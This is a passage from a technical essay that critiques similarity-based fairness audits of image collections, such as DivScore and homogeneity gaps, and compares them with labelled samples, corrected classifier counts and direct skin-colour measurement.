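The figure of 0.08 may be too high as a measure of skin tone alone, because comparing skin tones in PPB is almost the same as comparing continents. In the same table, 570 of the 589 darker-skinned parliamentarians sit in African parliaments, and 590 of the 681 lighter-skinned ones sit in European parliaments.

The photographs differ between parliaments too. Buolamwini and Gebru report that the European portraits generally have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. The Swedish portraits all have a shadow on the face, and those from Rwanda and Senegal vary more in pose and lighting than the others. Dress and backdrops may also differ, but nobody seems to have measured this. An encoder that picked up any of these differences would give people with similar skin tones more similar embeddings for reasons unrelated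 to skin.

African parliaments supply 97% of the darker group and 13% of the lighter group, a difference of 83 percentage points. If photographic style shifts the average embedding between continents, 83% of that shift appears between the skin-tone means. Because γ depends on the square of the shift, style alone produces about 70% as much γ between the skin-tone groups as between continents. If style produced a γ of 0.11 between continents, an encoder that ignored skin would still have a skin-tone gap of about 0.08. Style adds almost nothing to the gender gap, because African parliaments supply 51% of the women and 53% of the men.

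The effects of photographic style and skin tone could oppose each other, though. If African parliaments used brighter lighting, for instance, it might cancel part of the difference that darker skin makes.

The labels and photographs are unlikely to be the main reason the gap in PPB is small. Dividing a continuous range of skin tones into two groups may account for part of it, but PPB's groups are unusually distinct, and differences between countries probably made them easier to separate. A gap of only 0.08 under these conditions makes it more likely that the encoder represents skin tone weakly or that cosine similarity captures it poorly. The gap could be even smaller in a web collection with more people near the dividing line.

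The link with country also makes it harder to use a linear probe to decide between those two explanations. A probe that detected only the continent, and predicted "darker" for Africa and "lighter" for Europe, would be right for 91% of the parliamentarians.

The South African portraits would provide a better test. They show 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people, and they have the most consistent pose and lighting in the dataset. If γ fell to nearly zero among them, the published 0.08 would mostly reflect differences between parliaments. If it stayed near 0.08, those differences could not be the main source. Buolamwini and Gebru used this subset to check whether differences in image quality explained the errors of commercial gender classifiers, and found much the same pattern of errors as in the full dataset. Nobody appears to have published the similarity gaps for the South African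 portraits.

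## Choosing better control images

Keswani and Celis replace the random control set but keep the encoder, cosine similarity and skin-tone labels. Some portraits separate the groups much better than others, so the researchers label more images than they need and keep the most useful ones. They call the result an *adaptive control set*.

### The selection algorithm

For PPB, the auditor starts with 200 labelled portraits and picks 50.

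1. For each labelled image, compute its average similarity to the rest of its own group and subtract its average similarity to the other group. This is the image's score.
2. Take the image with the highest score in group 0.
3. For each remaining image in group 0, find the chosen image it most resembles. Subtract α times that similarity from its score, and add the image with the highest result to the control set.
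4. Repeat step 3 until there are 25 images, then do the same for group 1.

For an image x in group 0, the score in step 1 is approximately x · (m₀ − m₁), so the algorithm favours images far out on their own group's side. The penalty in step 3 stops it from choosing 25 near-copies of one portrait.

Keswani and Celis set α to 1 for PPB and 0.1 for Twitter posts, and say that it is unclear how best to choose it. A value of 1 is high for skin tone because the skin-tone means are 0.40 apart, so no portrait can score above about 0.40. With α at 1, a portrait whose closest match in the control set has a cosine of 0.7 loses 0.4 more than one whose closest match has a cosine of 0.3, and this difference is about as large as the best possible score. Variety may therefore have influenced the skin-tone selection as much as separation did.

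### Smaller errors, but a biased average

On PPB, selection raised the gap, measured against the control set, from 0.35 to 0.96 for gender and from 0.08 to 0.34 for skin tone. The estimates varied less from run to run, and the improvement was large for skin tone. But the average estimate, which had matched the true disparity with random control sets, no longer did. Keswani and Celis describe the new estimates as "possibly-biased but tighter" and don't quantify the bias.

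They also report that small selected sets had lower error than random sets of the same size. But on PPB they tested this only on collections with a disparity of 0, where a method that pulls every estimate towards zero would do well.

The test on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, is more demanding. It used about 20,000 images and 29 facial attributes, such as having a moustache, but didn't cover skin tone. In each of 25 runs, Keswani and Celis labelled 500 other photographs, chose 50 as controls and used those 50 for all 29 collections. The accurate gender estimates mentioned earlier came from these selected sets, and random control sets had larger errors.

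They also applied the method to Twitter posts in African-American and White English, representing each post by the average of its word embeddings. Selected control sets again gave smaller errors than random ones in most cases. This was a fairly easy test, because they kept only posts that a language model assigned to one of the two dialects with at least 99% probability.

### Where the bias comes from

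Selection breaks DivScore's first condition, because the chosen women and dark-skinned people are no longer typical of their groups.

Suppose, for example, that the skin-tone means lie at 0.20 and −0.20 along the line that joins them, which matches the published gap of 0.08. The selected halves average 0.40 and −0.40, and nothing else differs. The auditor then tests a collection of only dark-skinned people, so the true disparity is 1.

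| | Random control set | Selected control set |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within each half (u₀, u₁) | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Similarity between the halves (*l*) | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Collection against the dark half (a₀) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Collection against the light half (a₁) | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Rescaled scores (s₀, s₁) | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Estimated disparity | 1 | 0.50 |

Selection has raised the denominators from 0.08 to 0.32, so chance errors in the averages distort the results much less. But the selected dark-skinned people resemble one another more than they resemble the collection. This gap in similarity affects DivScore as if some of the collection were light-skinned, which in this example halves every disparity.

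Part of the fall in the standard errors may come from this shrinkage. Halving every estimate also halves the standard errors, without making the estimates more informative. We would need the total error, including the bias, to judge whether selection helped.

Keswani and Celis write that their error bound still holds if the selected gap replaces γ. But the bound divides by the gap between the control set and the wider population, while DivScore divides by similarities within the control set. The two divisors agree on average for a random control set, but not for a selected one.

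This suggests a simple correction, which they don't try. The auditor has labels for all 200 portraits, so they can compare all the labelled dark-skinned people with the selected dark half, and do the same for the light-skinned people. In the example, these averages are 0.08 and −0.08, and using them in place of u₀ and *l* gives the correct value, s₀ = (0.08 + 0.08)/0.16 = 1. The auditor then computes the score from the selected images and sets its scale using the full labelled set, as in the ratio estimators of Vaz and colleagues. Using the same images for both purposes would leave some bias, which the auditor could reduce by choosing the controls from one part of the labelled set and calibrating on the other.

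Choosing which data to label raises a similar problem. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) explains that picking the most informative cases produces a sample that no longer represents the population, and proposes weights to correct this. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) gives each case a known probability of being labelled, which allows an unbiased estimate with lower variance. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) extends the idea to averages over pairs, such as DivScore's average similarity within a half.

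Such weights can't directly correct DivScore's selected sets. The algorithm always selects the highest-scoring portrait, so a less typical one may have no chance of being chosen, and weighting the chosen portraits can't make up for its absence. Recalibrating on all the labels avoids this problem.

### Fifty controls, but 200 or 500 labels

Keswani and Celis describe selecting a control set as slightly more work than drawing one at random. In their experiments, however, selection took four times as many labels for PPB and ten times as many for CelebA, because someone had to label 200 or 500 images before the algorithm could choose 50.

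A fairer comparison would give the random method all 200 labels too. With 100 control images in each half, the squared sampling errors of the two group means would total at most about 0.02, which is an eighth of the squared distance between the skin-tone means, down from half. That is close to the ratio for gender with 50 labels, so using all 200 portraits as controls might have made the skin-tone estimates almost as steady as the gender ones, without the bias. Keswani and Celis compare control sets of equal size, which doesn't test this.

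The extra labels may still be worthwhile if the auditor can reuse the control set. On CelebA, 500 labels served 29 collections, while labelling 50 images from each would have taken 1,450 labels.

### The published gaps don't fit together

The selected gap of 0.96 for gender is too large to be consistent with the random gap of 0.35. Let t₀ and t₁ be the average embeddings of the two selected halves, after scaling each embedding to length 1. If the gap compares the population with the control set and averages over both groups, it is

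selected gap = ½(m₀ − m₁) · (t₀ − t₁)

t₀ and t₁ each have length at most 1, so their difference has length at most 2. The selected gap is therefore at most ‖m₀ − m₁‖ = √(2γ), which is 0.84 for gender and 0.40 for skin tone. The published skin-tone value of 0.34 is below its limit but surprisingly close to it. Reaching the limit would require all the selected images in a group to have identical embeddings, pointing exactly along the line between the means.

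The formula printed in the paper must be a misprint, because its result is always zero. It subtracts the second group's similarity to its own half from the first group's, then averages this difference with the same subtraction in the opposite order.

The simplest explanation is that Keswani and Celis added the differences for the two groups instead of averaging them. All four published gaps would then be twice as large as the definition implies.

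| | Random gap, halved | Selected gap, halved | Limit for the selected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.175 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Skin tone | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

They may instead have measured the selected gap within the control set, where it can be as high as 2. Either way, the random gap for gender is 4.4 times the one for skin tone, so the contrast between the attributes remains. But if they did sum the differences, both attributes are harder to estimate than the published gaps suggest.

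The figures also give a rough idea of the size of the bias. If selection only moved the two halves outward along the line between the means, as in the invented example, DivScore would return 36% of the true gender disparity and 24% of the true skin-tone disparity. If the selected gaps are similarities within the control set, those percentages rise to 60% and 49%. The CelebA estimates were too accurate for the shrinkage to have been this severe, at least on those photographs. This may be partly because some of the attributes are themselves signs of gender. For example, men with moustaches probably look more like a selected set of unmistakable men than the average man does.

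### Who gets left out

A control set that separates women from men as sharply as possible may consist of stereotypical women and men. Keswani and Celis raise this objection and warn that such a set might leave out transgender people. They don't report who was in the sets their algorithm chose, but studies of gender classifiers suggest which people the algorithm would tend to leave out.

Hair length is one likely factor. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested IBM's Watson gender classifier on 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments as PPB. The table shows how often it classified women correctly.

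| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

In these portraits, all the men had short hair, as did 72% of the dark-skinned women and 46% of the light-skinned women. If the selection algorithm picked only long-haired women, about 27% of them would be dark-skinned, compared with 42% of all the women in the dataset. A control set chosen for gender could therefore underrepresent dark-skinned women, and the audit would tend to undercount women in collections with many short-haired, dark-skinned women.

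Classifiers use other cues besides hair. When Muthukumar and colleagues cropped hair out of the pictures, classifiers still made more mistakes on dark-skinned women. A network they trained could classify a face as female from parts of the lips, eyes and cheeks alone, and they suspect it had learned to rely on make-up because it was trained on photographs of celebrities. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) used synthetic faces to vary one attribute at a time, and found more errors for women with shorter hair but almost no effect of hair length for men.

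A newer encoder may not avoid the problem. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) found in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that CLIP often misgendered people whose hairstyle didn't fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use he/him pronouns.

For transgender people, the problem arises before an auditor selects control images. According to CU Boulder's *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019), commercial services misclassified them more than a third of the time and never recognised non-binary genders. DivScore's two halves also leave out non-binary people. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) argues that gender is a matter of self-identification, which an auditor can't determine from a photograph, however well they choose the controls.

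Selection by skin tone has a similar weakness. It tends to favour portraits at the two ends of the range and leave out people near the boundary between types 3 and 4. On PPB, it may also favour portraits whose lighting or backdrop is typical of African or European parliaments. Some of the rise from 0.08 to 0.34 could then come from photographic style, and that part would not help on web images.

The penalty for redundancy doesn't solve the problem because, like the image-selection algorithms that Celis and Keswani tested, it can reward a new backdrop as much as a different kind of person. Keswani and Celis acknowledge that the penalty doesn't guarantee a representative set. They recommend also curating the control set by hand, publishing it and asking the affected communities for feedback.

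Manual curation is practical for 50 images, and a reviewer could quickly notice that nearly all the women have long hair. But each less typical woman added will usually reduce the gap and bring back some of the variance that the algorithm's selection removed. This tradeoff is worth accepting, because a steady estimate is of little use if it systematically misses some women. Recalibrating on all the labels would help with the average only if the labelled pool includes less typical women in realistic numbers.

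Publishing the set also means publishing people's faces next to their gender or skin type, so the auditor should have their consent. Xiang and colleagues collected photographs with consent and self-reported pronouns for an average of $10.75 each. At that price, a pool of 200 would cost about $2,150, plus fixed costs such as legal work and quality checks, which came to about $450,000 for their whole project.

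## Replacing similarity with labelled samples, classifiers or colour measurement

An auditor who labels 200 portraits to find 50 good controls could instead label 200 images from the collection under audit, which requires no embeddings. Other replacements for DivScore use a classifier to assign people to groups, software to measure their skin colour, or an encoder trained on people's judgements of who looks alike.

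### When a control set beats a random sample

If an auditor labels n images drawn at random from a collection in which group 0 has share p, the standard error of the estimated disparity is 2√(p(1 − p)/n). For 50 images from a balanced collection, this is the 0.14 given earlier, for both gender and skin tone. The sample also comes from the collection being audited, so the auditor doesn't have to assume that the people in the collection resemble those in another dataset.

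The ratio estimator's variance formula, given earlier, shows what a control set needs to match this. With 25 control images per group and a balanced collection, the standard error is 0.28 divided by the standardised separation, which is the distance between the groups' average scores measured in within-group spreads. A separation of 2 gives a standard error of 0.14. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the averages would then classify 84% of people correctly.

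Lopsided collections favour the random sample even more. The separation at which the two methods tie is

√(2(p² + (1 − p)²) / (p(1 − p)))

which rises from 2 for a balanced collection to 4.3 for one with 10% in group 0.

Skin tone is less likely than gender to reach a separation of 2. If the published gaps and the group means are accurate, gender reaches it as long as no more than about 21% of the within-group variance lies along the line between the means. For skin tone, the limit is about 4%. Nobody appears to have measured either percentage.

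These figures include only the noise from the control set and apply to one collection. Reusing the control set for 96 searches reduces the number of labels needed but doesn't make each estimate more accurate. The auditor could also use the same total number of labels for either method, labelling 50 images per collection or one large control set for all collections. The next table shows the separation at which the two methods would be equally accurate for balanced collections. The last two columns also account for random variation among the images in each collection, and for 50 labels covering a large part of a small collection.

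| Collections audited | Control-set noise only | 500 images in each | 100 images in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 96 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Sharing a control set therefore helps with large collections. It hardly helps with the top 100 results of a search, because 100 images are too few to average out the variation in their scores. Even with an unlimited control set, the separation would have to be about 2.

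If the 25 women in a shared control set happen to be unusual, all 96 estimates are off, and averaging them doesn't remove the error. Errors from 96 separate random samples are independent, so they largely cancel in the average.

The main drawback of random samples is repeated labelling, but this can be cheap. At the 3 cents an image that Feng and Shah paid for gender labels, 50 labels for each of 96 searches would cost $144. Skin-tone labels may need more raters, and errors in the labels bias the result. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a true disparity of −0.60 would be measured as −0.48.

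### Adding predictions to a labelled sample

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a model to get more out of a small random sample. The model predicts a label for every image in the collection, and the auditor uses the labelled sample to correct the average prediction:

estimated share = average prediction in the collection + average of (label − prediction) in the sample

Suppose a model predicts that 18% of the people in a collection are dark-skinned. In a random sample of 50 people, it predicts that 10 are dark-skinned, while human annotators label 6 as dark-skinned. The model's figure is 8 percentage points too high in the sample, so subtracting 8 points from 18% gives a corrected estimate of 10% for the collection.

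The method calculates its correction from the collection under audit, so it doesn't need to assume prior probability shift. A biased model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If yes-or-no predictions are wrong 10% of the time, equally often in both directions, 50 labels from a large balanced collection give a standard error of 0.09, compared with 0.14 without the predictions. At an error rate of 25% the predictions no longer help, and above that they increase the standard error. The auditor can avoid this by giving the predictions less weight when they correlate weakly with the labels.

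Vaz and colleagues propose a related method for auditors who already have a control set. It averages the ratio estimate with the share in a small labelled sample from the collection, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller estimated error. They tested it on five datasets with 10 to 50 labels. The combined estimate did about as well as the better of the two when one was much more accurate, and cut the error by about 30% when their accuracy was similar.

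The next table gives the standard errors of disparity for a large balanced collection, with 50 labels in the control set, 50 in the sample, or both.

| Standardised separation | Random sample | Control set | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

In this balanced case, prediction-powered inference with well-chosen weights gives the same standard errors as those in the last column. It needs only the 50 labels from the collection, if a model with that separation already exists. It is also safer than the combined estimate, whose weights reflect random error. A control set that doesn't match the collection can get a large weight in that estimate because its own estimates vary little, even though they are wrong.

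Neither method helps much if the model barely separates the groups. With a weak score for skin tone, the auditor would have little more than the random sample to rely on, but that is still better than DivScore's estimates with 50 random controls.

### Correcting a classifier's count

An auditor can also train a linear probe, or ask a vision-language model which group each person belongs to, and count the answers. The raw count is biased even when the classifier is good. Suppose it recognises 90% of dark-skinned people and wrongly labels 10% of light-skinned people as dark-skinned. In a collection that is 10% dark-skinned, it reports

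0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18%

Mistakes about the large group far outnumber those about the small one, and adding more images doesn't correct the resulting bias. Adjusted count, the correction described earlier, gives an estimated share of (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 10%.

Tasche quotes researchers who argue that a mediocre classifier is good enough for estimating shares because false positives and false negatives can cancel, but in this example they cancel only when the collection is balanced. The correction removes the bias at other shares, but it magnifies random error when the classifier is poor. In Tasche's calculation with 100 unlabelled images, a standardised separation of 0.1 gives the estimated share a standard error of 1.0, so the estimate is useless.

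The auditor also has to estimate the two error rates. If this is done with 25 labelled people per group, the corrected disparity in the 10% example has a standard error of about 0.14. Labelling 50 randomly chosen images from the collection instead would give a standard error of 0.08. So even a classifier that is right 90% of the time can give a less precise estimate than a small random sample. Classifiers do best on gender in clear photographs, where linear classifiers on CLIP embeddings have been more than 99% accurate.

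Keeping the classifier's probabilities instead of turning them into yes-or-no answers can reduce the error. Vaz and colleagues found that corrected averages of probabilities were more accurate than corrected counts in essentially every scenario they tested. Both were generally more accurate than uncorrected counts, except when the true share was near 50%, as it was in the labelled data.

Adjusted count depends on prior probability shift, as DivScore does. If the true share is 10%, but the false positive rate is 10% in the labelled images and 5% in the collection, perhaps because the collection has better lighting, the raw count is 13.5% and the corrected estimate is 4.4%. The correction therefore makes the estimate less accurate.

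Vaz and colleagues offer a partial check. They find the mixture of the two labelled groups' scores that best matches the scores in the collection, then test whether the remaining mismatch is too large to be due to chance. In simulations, the test usually detected a collection whose scores no mixture could reproduce. But it can't detect a change that makes the scores resemble a mixture. If every woman in an all-female collection had short hair, for example, their scores might look like those of a mixed group, and the collection would pass the test even though the estimate was wrong.

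The audit of image generators by Mucher and colleagues shows how much the correction can matter. They ran 150 prompts through three generators, making 100 portraits per prompt with each, or 45,000 in total. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the portraits into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other, and two members of the team then labelled a random sample of 300.

Gemini agreed with the two human raters almost as closely as they agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.715, compared with 0.786). But agreement on the Hispanic category was only 0.463. Most of these disagreements were between Hispanic and White, and Gemini tended to answer "Hispanic" for people whom the human raters called White.

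Mucher and colleagues compare Gemini's counts directly with US census figures, though they warn that the Hispanic results are unreliable. They find that Imagen 4 Fast consistently overrepresents Hispanic people in response to prompts about places. Gemini's errors also inflate the Hispanic count, so they could explain some of that excess.

Their 300 labels could correct the overall totals through prediction-powered inference, but not the results for single prompts, because 300 images spread over 450 combinations of prompt and generator come to less than one each. Adjusted count could use the same error rates for every prompt, but Gemini may make different mistakes on portraits for "Nguyen" and for "Baltimore". With several groups, the correction also means solving a set of equations that become unstable when the classifier often confuses two groups, which is another form of DivScore's small-denominator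 problem.

### Measuring skin colour directly

Colour measurement needs no group labels and avoids splitting a continuous range of skin tones into two groups. Mucher and colleagues used a network to find the skin pixels in a portrait, averaged their colour, and converted the average to CIELAB, which describes a colour by its lightness (L*, from 0 to 100) and its positions on a red–green axis and a yellow–blue axis. The positions on these two axes together give the hue.

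Measuring colour revealed a difference that counting by race would miss. Among the people Gemini labelled Black, average lightness was 31.5 in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 in those from Flux Schnell and 50.1 in those from Imagen 4 Fast.

However, lightness also depends on how much light falls on the face. By the CIELAB formula, halving the light on skin with an L* of 52 lowers it to about 38. That drop of 14 is three quarters of the difference between Stable Diffusion and Imagen, and it takes the skin below an L* of 40, where Gemini labelled most faces Black. Mucher and colleagues tried to keep the style constant by asking for symmetrical ID photos with clean backgrounds, which an auditor of web photographs can't do, and they acknowledge that lighting and shadows can still distort the results.

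Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tried to correct for the light afterwards. The study covered 3,200 images that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 produced from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". The procedure had four main steps:

1. Even out the contrast, then mix the result half and half with the original image.
2. Treat the brightest background pixels as white, and shift all the colours to match.
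3. Keep only the facial skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth.
4. Group the remaining pixels by colour, average the largest groups, and find the nearest swatch on each of three skin-tone scales.

According to Balestrio, warm lighting and colour grading make skin measure darker if the second step is missing. But that step relies on something in the background being white, and a sunset or a yellow wall would make it shift the colours wrongly. It also corrects the colour of the light better than its brightness, so a face in shadow can still come out too dark.

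Make-up is harder to remove. Women's skin measured darker than men's, and Balestrio suggests this is partly because the generators often gave women blush and warm-toned make-up, while men more often appeared in flatter, cooler light. Balestrio bases this explanation on looking at the images, not on a separate measurement. Comparing cheeks with foreheads, where people rarely wear blush, would be a simple test. If the explanation is right, a collection with more women could seem to contain darker-skinned people even when it doesn't.

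Random lighting errors largely cancel in a collection's average skin colour, but not in the share of people below a lightness cut-off. If few people are dark-skinned, more light-skinned people will fall below the cut-off by mistake than dark-skinned people will rise above it, as with an uncorrected classifier. An auditor who needs a share could treat measured lightness as a prediction and correct it with a labelled sample. Lightness may well separate skin-tone groups better than similarity between general-purpose embeddings does, but neither audit tested this.

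### Embeddings trained on human judgements

Auditors need to compare the people in images, but general-purpose encoders compare whole images. Two projects therefore trained embeddings on human judgements of similarity. In both, raters saw three pictures at a time and picked the person who differed most from the other two.

Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, collected 638,180 such judgements of 4,921 faces from 1,645 people. They told the raters to ignore pose, expression, lighting, accessories and background. They then trained a network to predict the choices and found that it needed only 22 of its 128 dimensions. Several of these matched categories such as "male", "black" and "east asian", although they had not given the network such labels.

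On faces from outside the training set, the network predicted the raters' choices 57.5% of the time. A network trained to recognise ImageNet objects predicted them 41.7% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. This supports the idea that object-recognition embeddings are a poor measure of how alike two people look.

The same project also tested the embedding as an auditing tool. *Human-Centric Visual Diversity Auditing* (2022) had already proposed this use with the same number of judgements. Andrews and colleagues drew sets of 100 images with different group shares and tried to find the most balanced one. They used only the number in each embedding most relevant to the attribute, rather than the whole embedding, to avoid noise from the irrelevant numbers. The resulting scores correlated strongly with the true imbalance. But this task is easier than DivScore's, because the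 scores only rank sets by balance and don't show which group is in the majority or by how much.

*Generalized People Diversity* started with CoCa, an encoder trained on images and text. The paper used phrases about people to reduce each embedding from 1,408 numbers to 12, removed some information about the background, and adjusted the embeddings with 30,000 sets of three images. It then used them to choose varied results from Celis and Keswani's occupation images. Raters judged the new selection more diverse than the original about 58 percentage points more often than they judged it less diverse. When the selection used unmodified CoCa embeddings, they judged it less diverse more often, by about 31 points.

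Neither project appears to have measured the similarity gap for skin tone, but one result from *Generalized People Diversity* suggests that the gap might stay small. In each of 100 sets of three people, one person was the odd one out in gender expression, another in skin tone, and the third in neither. Raters picked the person with the different gender expression 81 times, the one with the different skin tone 11 times, and the third person 8 times.

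The project used only eight raters, and its results don't mean that people overlook skin tone when everyone has the same gender expression. But an embedding that reproduces the raters' judgements would probably keep gender groups further apart than skin-tone groups. It could still help with skin tone by removing variation from backdrops and other irrelevant features, which would reduce the spread of the scores even if the gap between skin-tone groups stayed the same.

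The judgements also depend on who makes them. The best versions of the network by Andrews and colleagues learned how much weight each rater gave to each feature, and randomly swapping the raters' identities reduced one version's accuracy from 61.7% to 52.8%. Asking raters to compare people by skin tone alone would produce skin-tone labels in another form, and raters would probably disagree about them for the same reasons they disagree about ordinary labels.

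## What similarity scores can show in fairness audits

DivScore converts similarities into an estimate of disparity. Some audits skip that step and report the similarities, or a difference between them, as a measure of bias. These numbers depend on the encoder as well as the images.

### Equal imbalances with unequal scores

Suppose a collection is 80% group 0 and 20% group 1, so its disparity is 0.6. If the two groups are equally compact, the unscaled score is the similarity gap times the disparity. With the published gaps, this is 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 for gender and 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.048 for skin tone. An auditor who compared these scores would think the gender imbalance was more than four times as large, although both splits are 80/20. Even a collection of only dark-skinned people would score 0.08 for skin tone, the same as the gender score of a collection with 61% women.

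Unscaled scores can still rank collections by a single attribute, as long as the encoder and control set stay the same and the people in each group look similar across collections. They can't be used to compare attributes or encoders.

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, reported unscaled cosine similarities for the image generator Stable Diffusion. They generated 50 images for each prompt and compared the CLIP embedding of each image from one prompt with that of each image from another. Images of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.64 with images of men, 0.59 with images of women and 0.41 with images of people of nonbinary gender. They concluded that men are the generator's default for "a person".

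The difference of 0.05 between men and women could come from very different mixes of men and women in the "person" images. If the average cosine within each group were the same, and 0.05 higher than the average between the groups, all the "person" images would show men. If it were 0.25 higher, only 60% would. The split could even be equal, if the average cosine among images of men were 0.10 higher than among images of women. An auditor needs the averages within and between the groups to tell these cases apart.

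The conclusion is plausible. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) ran a gender classifier on 10,000 images of "a person" from a later version, Stable Diffusion XL, and the classifier labelled 65% of them male. Ghosh and Caliskan chose not to count men and women by eye, to avoid misgendering anyone. They did rate how alike pairs of images looked, and the ratings matched the cosine similarities well, but two portraits can look alike for reasons other than gender.

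Ghosh and Caliskan also consider the objection that they measured CLIP's bias rather than the generator's. They reply that Stable Diffusion itself uses CLIP, so CLIP's biases are part of what they were studying. This reply is incomplete because, as they describe it, the generator uses CLIP's text encoder, while their comparison uses its image embeddings. If those embeddings placed portraits in general closer to men's portraits, the score would make the default look male even for a balanced set of images.

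CLIP responds unevenly to different groups. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) compared synthetic faces with neutral phrases such as "a photo of a person". Asian women's faces had the highest similarity to these phrases and Black men's the lowest. The study therefore subtracted each face's similarity to the neutral phrase before testing words such as "friendly". This removes an offset between groups, but it doesn't put different attributes on the same scale.

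### The homogeneity gap

In their November 2026 audit of three image generators, Mucher and colleagues also measured how much the images within each group resembled one another. Their *homogeneity gap* is the average cosine similarity within a group minus the average cosine similarity between that group and the others. They interpret a high value as a possible sign of stereotyped output. They calculated the gap with CLIP, which captures the overall look of a picture, and with InsightFace, an encoder for faces.

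With the face encoder, the gap for Black-classified images from Flux Schnell was 0.110. For Asian-classified images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen 4 Fast, the gaps were 0.088 and 0.106 with CLIP, and 0.065 and 0.083 with the face encoder, respectively. Mucher and colleagues take this to mean that the Asian-classified images were more alike in style than in facial features. But raw gaps from two encoders aren't on the same scale, so comparing them requires the average cosine similarity between random images for each encoder.

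The homogeneity gap is the same quantity as one of DivScore's denominators. If group 0 is the group of interest and group 1 is everyone else, then

homogeneity gap = u₀ − *l* = γ + b

γ reflects the distance between the group means, and b is positive if group 0 is the more compact. A gap of 0.110 could come from γ = 0.110 and b = 0, which would mean that the group is no more uniform than the rest, or from γ = 0.05 and b = 0.06, which would mean that it is more uniform. A generator could produce very varied Black faces and the gap could still be large, if the encoder easily distinguishes Black faces from others.

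Real faces can produce unequal gaps too. In the face-recognition results of Sarridis and colleagues, the same subtraction gives 0.0201 for African celebrities and 0.0008 for Caucasian ones, a 25-fold difference. These figures can't be subtracted from those for generated faces because they come from a different encoder with much smaller gaps overall.

Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that racial groups may cluster because of shared physical features. They respond that they compare groups, prompts and skin tones with one another and look for disproportionate similarity. This would be enough if the encoder separated every group equally well, but the celebrity results give reason to doubt that. Images classified as Black had the highest within-group similarity in all three generators, which could be due to a tendency to stereotype that the generators share or to a property of the encoders.

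Racial mix also affects the comparison by prompt. A prompt that returns people of one race will have a higher average similarity than one that returns a mixture, even if the faces within each race are equally varied. For two equally compact races, the average similarity of a single-race set is γ/2 higher than that of an even mixture. In Imagen 4 Fast, the gaps for the surnames Nguyen, Kim and Tran were 0.239, 0.237 and 0.219. All three generators matched the census closely for "Kim", so part of that prompt's large gap may come from getting the surname's demographics right.

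The largest difference was by skin tone. Imagen 4 Fast's darkest faces, with a lightness below 40, had an average facial similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for faces with a lightness of 40 to 55. The darkest group had only 40 images. If each face's average similarity to the others varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.03, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. But that assumes the 40 images are independent, and they could have come from a few prompts.

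Race probably also explains some of the difference. Most faces with a lightness below 40 were classified as Black, while the next group may be more racially mixed. If pairs of the same race were 0.1 more similar than pairs of different races, an even mixture of four races would have an average similarity 0.075 lower than a single race, which is about a third of the observed difference of 0.222. The generators may well have drawn darker-skinned people with less variety, but these figures don't show how much less.

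Mucher and colleagues adapted their method from AlDahoul and colleagues, who used embeddings from their own race classifier to measure the average cosine similarity among 1,000 Stable Diffusion XL images of each race. An encoder trained to classify faces by race may place faces of the same race close together even when they differ in other ways. After AlDahoul and colleagues retrained the generator on varied photographs from Flickr, the average cosine similarity among Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41. This comparison is more convincing because the encoder and the group were the same both times, so the generated images must have changed.

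An auditor could separate the generator's effect from the encoder's by calculating the same gaps for photographs of real people. The Chicago Face Database would suit the audit by Mucher and colleagues, whose prompts asked for ID-style photographs, because it contains standardised portraits of people who reported their own race and gender. If real Black faces had a gap of 0.09 in the face encoder, only 0.02 of Flux Schnell's 0.110 gap would remain unexplained. If the real gap were 0.03, the unexplained part would be 0.08.

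The real photographs should match the generated ones in lighting, pose and expression, as well as in the mix of groups, genders and ages. Hausladen and colleagues found that changing the lighting altered CLIP's scores about as much as changing a person's age, and that smiling had a larger effect than age. Ordinary web photographs would vary more in lighting, pose and expression than ID photographs, so comparing the generated faces with them could make the generated faces seem too uniform.

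### Assigning people to the nearest average

Similarity can also assign each person to a group. *Bias at the End of the Score*, from April 2026, studies reward models, which score generated images for qualities such as human preference. To see whether optimising for these scores changed the people pictured, the researchers needed to assign a race and gender to each image:

1. Divide the Chicago Face Database into eight groups by race (Asian, Black, Latino or White) and gender (female or male).
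2. Average the CLIP embeddings in each group and scale the average to length 1.
3. Compare a generated image with all eight averages, and assign it the race and gender of the closest one.

By this method, 89.2% of the images that started as non-White became White after optimisation with the reward model HPS, compared with 76.1% with the reward model ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP.

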